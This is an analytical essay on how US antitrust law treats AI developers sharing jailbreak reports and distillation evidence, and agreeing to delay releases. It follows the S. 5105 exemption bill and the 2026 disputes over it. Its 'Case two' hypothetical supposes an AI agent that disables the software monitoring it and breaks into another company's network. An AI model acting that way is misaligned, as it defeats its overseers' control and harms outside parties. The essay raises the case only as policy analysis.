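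A company that knows a rival will launch on March 3 can move its own launch or hold back a discount, but it can't use the date to fix a security flaw. If the two companies exchange release dates and both then delay, a plaintiff can offer the exchange as evidence that they agreed to delay. If they did agree, a court might treat the agreement as a restriction of output and condemn it without considering their reasons.

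There is one good security reason to disclose a new model's release date in advance. If the model is very good at finding software flaws, software makers need time to fix their products before it comes out. Most of them don't compete with the developer, so telling them raises little antitrust concern. But Google and Microsoft make both widely used software and AI models. A developer that wanted to protect their users would have to tell the two companies' security engineers the date and get them to promise not to share it with anyone else.

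Some reports fit more than one row of the table. For example, a report of a jailbreak found on an unreleased model also reveals that the model exists and has reached testing. The developer can often avoid this disclosure by removing the model's name and version, though its rivals will then find the fault harder to reproduce.

### Asking the government first

A company unsure whether a plan is lawful can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. It sends the head of the Antitrust Division a description of the plan and the relevant documents. The division's staff can ask for more information and talk to customers or competitors. The department then replies that it doesn't intend to challenge the plan, that it might, or that it declines to say. It can change its position later, but it doesn't normally bring criminal charges over conduct that a company has fully disclosed. The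 FTC offers similar advisory opinions.

The department used this process for cybersecurity long before the 2014 statement. In October 2000, it told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information about security vulnerabilities. The institute had promised to limit the exchange to security matters, leave out prices and future plans, and not recommend particular products. An AI developer could make the same promises about jailbreaks and account traces, but it would find it hard to leave out future plans when warning others about an unreleased model.

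Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, while a dangerous jailbreak may need a response the same day. The delay is a good reason not to request a letter for each report, but a single letter could cover a standing arrangement. The agencies can also move faster. In March 2020, they promised to answer requests related to COVID-19 and public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

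The procedure suits the FMF poorly for two other reasons. First, it covers proposed conduct, and the members have been sharing information since March 2025, though they could still ask about something new, such as sharing with non-members or discussing how to counter distillation. Second, the department publishes its letters and, in most cases, the requests behind them, so a request would probably reveal terms of the 2025 agreement that the FMF has kept private. This may be one reason the members have not announced a request.

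### Guidelines withdrawn and not replaced

Until December 2024, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the two agencies issued in 2000. The agencies withdrew them in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, later said the decision had "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to AI Central.

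AI developers may have lost less than this suggests. The guidelines weren't about AI, and their general safety zone covered only companies that together held no more than 20% of a market. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the FMF's other members would surely exceed that. A separate safety zone for research required at least three comparable efforts outside the group, and lawyers could argue about whether SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese developers qualified. Still, the guidelines explained how the agencies would analyze a collaboration, which would have helped a lawyer assess a new kind of agreement.

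In February 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and the comment period closed in May. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several other organizations asked for guidance on AI security. The International Center for Law & Economics suggested a safe harbor for research collaborations with up to 25% of a market, which probably wouldn't help the largest developers either. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) still described the agencies as updating the guidelines.

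In September, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, alluded to the 2014 statement as a possible model, and Bloomberg reported that the department was considering guidance on AI safety. Antitrust experts were still calling for such guidance in mid-November, and neither it nor replacement guidelines had become public by the start of December. Companies therefore have only the 12-year-old statement, which is about cybersecurity, and officials' encouraging remarks to guide them.

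### The September 2026 dispute

The argument about whether AI companies need special permission to discuss safety with one another became public on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express).

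OpenAI took a different view of the law. Two days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, and said the three companies didn't need a waiver to do so. He pointed to the airline industry, where companies also cooperate on safety, according to NDTV Profit.

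Amodei and Lehane may have had different conversations in mind. Lehane was probably right if the three companies were comparing attacks and test methods, but Amodei had much better reason to worry if they were discussing how fast each would train its next model. The companies haven't published what they discussed. Lehane's confidence is also a change of tone for OpenAI, which was among the developers that had suggested for years that antitrust concerns hindered collaboration on security.

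Ferguson was hostile to an exemption. Speaking for himself on the same day as Lehane, and without naming Anthropic, he said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought they wanted to create barriers to entry, which he compared to digging a moat.

Woodward was more welcoming, telling an audience in New York that if anyone at a frontier laboratory wanted to raise a concern, "they would get a meeting", according to Mondaq. That offer gives no protection by itself. A senior US official likewise said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's September report *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

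Two officials from the Biden administration also rejected an exemption, for different reasons. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, said legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work." He added that companies don't have to coordinate to make safe products. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products. Her argument supports enforcement against a company that releases an unsafe model, but it doesn't help a lawyer decide whether a company may tell a rival about a jailbreak.

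Smaller companies had a more direct interest. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" shouldn't write the rules. If the largest developers set a safety standard that required a hundred specialist staff, Cohere might be unable to meet it, while Google could do so easily. Gomez competes with these companies and has his own reasons to object, but antitrust law exists to prevent this harm. Sharing jailbreaks doesn't create the same barrier, although keeping them within a group of six puts outsiders at some disadvantage.

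The objections continued into the autumn. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. On October 7, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) described companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, which may mean the request had grown. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

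Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies to requests for business review letters. The same expert warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that reduced competition. The panel was small and anonymous, and the Chamber had asked it about companies slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. If experts think ordinary law with some guidance can handle even that, they would presumably say the same about sharing information on jailbreaks.

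### Sharing warnings and agreeing to slow down

Much of the dispute confused sharing information about threats with agreeing to slow development, which the law treats very differently. A developer that tells another about a threat leaves both free to decide what to build and when to sell it, but developers that agree to slow down each give up some of that freedom in return for the other's promise. Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to slow development collectively with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would be much more suspicious of the collective slowdown.

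*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had already warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei's plan included a possible version of such a pause, in which a model that reached a certain hacking ability would have to pass safety checks before its developer could continue. Each company would apply the rule to its own models, but rivals would have jointly set a rule that determined when their products could reach customers.

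Agreements that sound more modest can raise the same problem. The June executive order lets developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before its wider release. Suppose three companies think 90 days would be safer, but each fears losing customers if it waits alone. If they all promised to wait 90 days, they would remove that fear by restricting when they can all sell, and Just Security notes that public safety arguments do poorly even under the rule of reason. A bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks would protect some coordinated delays as well as information sharing.

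White House encouragement would not make such an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up gasoline prices. The Supreme Court held that officials' approval gave them no immunity, because only Congress could grant it. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord on September 29, promising to meet regularly and establish safety standards. These companies therefore need to be as careful at those meetings as anywhere else. Ferguson is now also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, while the FTC is investigating several AI companies.

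On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. As Stan explains, the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports, and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' responses as acceptance. They also argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk.

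An executive's public support for going slower falls short of a binding promise, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. But the case could discourage ordinary threat sharing. Lawyers who see a request for permission used as evidence of guilt may advise companies not to ask and tell engineers to put less in writing. Companies' discussions of jailbreaks could end up in the same court record as their discussions of pace, which is a good reason to hold the two in separate meetings with different people.

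A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a statute hasn't made an agreement with its rivals. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, outlined such legislation, including speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. Two days later, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, reported that there were still no new laws.

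### Export controls

The FMF has also asked for help with a question about export law that antitrust guidance would not settle. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if both people are in the United States. AI companies employ many foreign engineers, so if the government decided that details of a powerful model were controlled, a developer might need a license before sharing a report with a rival's security team. The export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June lasted only 18 days, but they showed how suddenly the government can make such a decision. Information that anyone can read generally falls outside the rules, so a company could face fewer export restrictions if it published a jailbreak for everyone, including attackers, than if it sent the jailbreak in confidence to five competitors. The rules on hacking tools make allowances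 for people who disclose software vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, but their drafters did not have in mind prompts that get a model to explain how to make a toxin.

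## The bill to protect AI threat sharing from antitrust liability

Guidance from the Justice Department wouldn't stop a state or a customer from suing, so some members of Congress want to change the law. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) on July 23, 2026. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides led a companion bill in the House.

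The bill would exempt companies' exchanges of information and help concerning certain AI risks from antitrust law, along with their agreements to delay or limit AI because of those risks. The sponsors have mostly promoted the exchanges, as a defense against Chinese companies that copy American models. The list of key provisions in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, doesn't mention agreed delays, although exempting them would change the law much more.

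### Who and what the bill covers

Any "non-Federal entity" could use the exemption. The term comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, where it covers companies, nonprofits, individuals, and state and local governments, but not foreign powers. The bill also applies to AI of any size, so a hospital or a testing contractor could share on the same terms as Google. It doesn't mention the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), but *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, names the FMF among the bodies through which companies could coordinate.

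A covered security risk is the potential for AI to do one of six things.

| What the AI could do | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Be stolen, distilled, weaponized, trained, developed or deployed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity one of them owns, controls or directs | A significant threat to national security |
| Help someone develop or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | Substantial help |
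| Disrupt critical infrastructure or make its operators lose control | A significant impact on security or public health or safety is reasonably likely |
| Weaken people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down | A substantial reduction |
| Improve AI autonomously | A substantial risk of one of the outcomes above |
| Be vulnerable to unauthorized access | A substantial risk of one of the outcomes above, or access that benefits or is directed by one of the four countries or an entity it controls |

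A covered purpose is protecting against, identifying, evaluating, testing, analyzing, preventing, investigating or mitigating one of these risks.

These definitions would settle some doubtful cases. It is unclear today whether a developer may tell rivals how an unreleased model scored on a test of biological weapons knowledge. The bill would cover this disclosure, because the score concerns a covered risk and testing is a covered purpose. A warning that a contractor's test environment was open to the internet would probably qualify too, because it bears on whether developers can contain their models, though it fits poorly under the FMF's own agreement. Defrauding pensioners is not a covered risk, so companies sharing information about a model that is only good at that would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

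The exemption also covers "assistance", which includes software, hardware, data and staff. One developer could lend another a team of engineers for a week, or give it a filter that blocks a particular attack.

### What would stay illegal

A one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists the bill's safeguards. The bill's text supports most of the list.

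| Safeguard in the summary | What the text provides |
|---|---|
| Price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization stay illegal | The exemption for sharing doesn't permit them, or exchanges of price or cost information. This limit doesn't apply to the exemption for agreed delays and restrictions |
| Companies bear the burden of proof | They must show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the bill allows |
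| The Justice Department gets written notice before any coordinated action | Companies must give notice before an agreed delay or restriction, but not before sharing information or assistance |
| Companies are liable for bad-faith conduct | A company that can't prove good faith loses the exemption. The bill adds no separate penalty |

The first gap may be deliberate, since an agreed delay itself restricts what companies sell. Price-fixing would remain illegal in practice, because a company could hardly show that its exclusive purpose was to reduce an AI risk. Boycotts are a harder case, because companies might have sincere security reasons for refusing to deal with someone.

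Despite the word "exclusive," an insubstantial part of the action may serve another purpose. The bill doesn't define how much is insubstantial.

The bill would require a company that receives information to use it for a covered purpose and to have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. The FMF's agreement already restricts use by contract, but the bill would let a court examine whether a company's controls were adequate. If a recipient passed a report to its sales staff, the recipient would lose the exemption, but the sender would keep it.

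The exemption is an affirmative defense, so a company that is sued has to raise it and prove that it applies. It wouldn't stop a plaintiff from filing a case or demanding internal messages. Customers and rivals could still sue over anything the exemption doesn't cover.

The exemption covers state antitrust laws through the 2015 Act's definition, but only to the extent that they are consistent with federal law. The Senate bill adds that state laws are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict." A state with stricter rules could argue that its law conflicts and so falls outside the exemption, which might allow some state lawsuits to proceed.

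The bill has no expiry date, but it borrows its definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" from the 2015 Act, which could lapse on December 11. If it does, a court would probably still apply the definitions as they stood, though the bill doesn't address this.

The bill removes only antitrust liability, although Schiff's office describes it as following the 2015 Act. A company could still face a lawsuit over privacy or breach of contract, or a penalty under export controls. The bill also lacks the 2015 Act's requirement to remove unrelated personal information before sharing.

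### Case one: account traces from a distillation campaign

Suppose developer A finds 3,000 accounts that all send the same instruction to make its model write out its reasoning. A suspects a Chinese competitor of distillation and wants to send developer B the instruction, the accounts' network addresses and some stolen card numbers.

The bill's list of risks includes distillation twice. The first entry requires a significant threat to national security. The last requires only that the access benefit one of the four countries or an entity that it owns, controls or directs. Even copying customer service dialogue could qualify under the last entry, because the bill counts systematic querying to copy a model's abilities as unauthorized access.

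But a private Chinese company isn't obviously owned, controlled or directed by its government, and the bill gives no test for this. Because the bill defines a risk as a "potential", A probably wouldn't have to prove who was behind the accounts before warning B. If the distiller were a startup in Texas, A would have to point to something like a substantial risk of helping someone build a weapon. That would be plausible for a model with strong hacking skills, but not for one that answers questions about parcel deliveries.

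A could send the warning immediately, without telling the Justice Department. It would have to leave out what each account paid, because the bill doesn't protect exchanges of price information.

The exclusive-purpose requirement could cause more trouble. Distillation reduces A's sales, and A's staff have probably complained about this in emails. A reseller that lost its accounts could sue and argue that A acted largely to protect its own revenue. A would reply that it meant to keep dangerous abilities from a hostile government, but both could be true, and the bill doesn't address companies that have two motives for the same act. The exemption could therefore fail in the kind of case its sponsors use to promote it.

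If A and B agreed to ban a reseller, the exemption for sharing wouldn't cover the boycott. They could instead notify the Justice Department that they planned to jointly limit the "use" of their models, and rely on the other exemption. The bill doesn't clearly rule this out.

### Case two: an agreed delay after a loss of control

Suppose an AI agent that company A is testing disables the software monitoring it and breaks into another company's network. Companies B and C plan to release similar models next month. The three companies agree to release nothing new for 60 days while they improve their safeguards.

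The fourth risk the bill covers is a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or contain AI, which closely fits this case. The bill would also expressly allow the agreement, which is legally risky today.

Before the delay starts, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice detailing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They can begin as soon as they send it, without waiting for a reply. But the bill has no exception for emergencies, so if they halted their releases overnight and sent the notice in the morning, the hours before the notice would seem to be unprotected.

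The companies would also have to talk before drafting the notice. The bill doesn't mention those talks, but it probably protects them as an exchange of information about a covered risk. If so, the companies could even compare release dates, as long as they left out prices and costs.

The bill doesn't limit how long the delay may last or require the companies to show that a shorter one wouldn't be enough. They could extend the 60-day delay to six months, though they would presumably need to send a new notice.

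If C was behind schedule and its managers wrote that the delay would let them catch up, C might be unable to prove an exclusive purpose. The bill refers to "the entity's actions", which suggests that A and B could still succeed with their own defenses, but it doesn't explain how one agreement can be lawful for two of its three parties.

Even if all three acted honestly, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the delay by showing that the delay was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. This might be the case if the delayed models were better at finding software flaws than anything defenders already had, while attackers were using a capable foreign model.

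The public might never learn of the notice, because the bill exempts it from freedom-of-information requests and lets the Justice Department use it only to seek an injunction. Customers might therefore not know they had anything to sue over. Read literally, the limit on the notice's use would also prevent the Antitrust Division from passing the warning to the government's AI testers, who might have been able to help other developers.

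### How Latta's June amendment differed

Latta had proposed adding an earlier version to the House's annual defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated June 18.

| | Latta's amendment | S. 5105 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint action it protects | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies for a delay or limit | Coordinating or agreeing on the delay or limit itself |
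| Who receives notice | The Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The head of the Antitrust Division |
| How a company loses protection | Either agency determines that it acted in bad faith or engaged unreasonably in anticompetitive acts, or the company fails to prove its defense | The company fails to prove its defense. A court can also stop honest conduct that is likely to increase overall risk |
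| What must be "exclusive" | The use of the information or assistance | The purpose of the action |
| Harm to national economic security through infrastructure | Listed | Not listed |
| State antitrust laws | The 2015 definition alone | The 2015 definition, plus the sentence on conflict |

Latta's amendment would give companies less certainty. Officials could apparently remove the protection on their own, and the text doesn't say whether that would expose earlier exchanges to lawsuits. The amendment also arguably protects conversations about a delay but not the agreement to delay. S. 5105 fixes both problems.

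For distillation, though, the June wording may be better for companies. Protection would depend on how they use the information, so a list of fraudulent accounts that B used only to ban distillers would qualify more easily, even if the bans also protected revenue.

### Supporters and critics

The bill has broader support than most AI legislation. The sponsors' lists of supporters include the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which worry about catastrophic risks, as well as conservative think tanks and trade associations. Google is the only frontier developer on the lists.

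Supporters mainly argue that the bill would let company lawyers approve information sharing. According to Just Security, current law isn't clear enough for a company's lawyers to let its researchers contact a rival's researchers directly. Employees of leading developers often cited this problem in off-the-record discussions. Legal review can be an even greater obstacle for a startup. This evidence is anonymous and comes from people who helped shape the bill, but it is consistent with the caution that the FMF's director described to Congress.

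Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that companies that could coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". I think this is the best argument for the sharing half of the bill. If companies still shared little under a clear exemption, Congress would know that competition or free-riding was the main obstacle and could consider requiring them to share.

Denise Anderson, who runs the health sector's sharing center, expects the bill to protect patients by removing barriers to warnings about AI threats. The bill doesn't require sharing, so that protection would depend on developers choosing to warn hospitals. Gale Slater of the think tank American Compass says sharing between rivals "can create competition risk" but thinks the exemption is well crafted to limit that risk.

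The main published objections don't name S. 5105. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites current and former enforcers who doubt the need for special treatment, but they are discussing antitrust exemptions in general. PYMNTS, citing The Hill, reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest companies. They were responding to Amodei's September call for a waiver, which came seven weeks after the sponsors introduced this bill.

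If Jonathan Kanter is right that legitimate safety work needs no exemption, the bill's protection for sharing jailbreaks or signs of fraud mostly adds legal certainty. His argument gives much less reason to think that agreed delays would be lawful without an exemption.

The bill's text has a more serious weakness, related to FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's warning about barriers to entry. The bill lets companies agree to limit the development, training or use of "artificial intelligence" without requiring that the AI be their own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent computing power to smaller developers, could notify the Justice Department that they considered a startup's model dangerous and then agree not to host it. The ban on boycotts wouldn't apply, because it limits only the exemption for sharing information.

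The three companies would still have to prove good faith and an exclusive purpose, which would be difficult if they sold competing models. But the startup might run out of money before a court ruled. Congress could remove most of this danger by applying the ban on boycotts to both exemptions, or by letting companies restrict only their own models.

The bill would also give smaller developers some protection, since they could exchange warnings without hiring specialist antitrust lawyers. But it would not give them a right to join the FMF's exchange or any other.

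### The defense bill and the position in December 2026

S. 5105 went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's bill tracker, *S. 5105 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026), lists no hearing or other committee activity. The sponsors had a better chance with the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.

The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* doesn't mention Latta's amendment among the technology provisions. Latta helped introduce the separate bill the next day, which suggests that the defense bill didn't include his amendment, though he might have wanted both the amendment and a separate bill.

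Schiff and Banks filed their text in the Senate as amendment 6561 to the defense bill. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which left it available for a later vote. The Senate hadn't begun debating the defense bill by early November, so it couldn't have adopted the amendment on the floor before then.

Press reports from September differ on what happened next. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, cited one unnamed person as saying that the legislation had been added to an annual defense bill. A day or two later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption earlier in the year. The past tense, and the word "sought" in the headline, suggest that they may have since lost it. Perhaps the senators managing the defense bill had promised to include the exemption in a package of agreed amendments, which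 would explain how it could be "secured" without a vote.

As of December 1, 2026, the antitrust exemption wasn't law. House and Senate negotiators were still settling the final defense bill, which could still include the exemption, but there was no public confirmation that it had survived. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a late push, supported by both parties' House leaders, to add limits on chip exports to China, but doesn't mention the exemption.

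If Congress leaves it out, the sponsors have until early January to pass it another way, before the current Congress ends and its unfinished bills expire. They could then reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats, including Schiff and Whitesides, will control both chambers. Whitesides co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation. Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor, is reworking a broader AI bill that would expand the reporting of safety incidents. That bill could include the exemption, but it would then combine the two things that Ferguson objected to combining.
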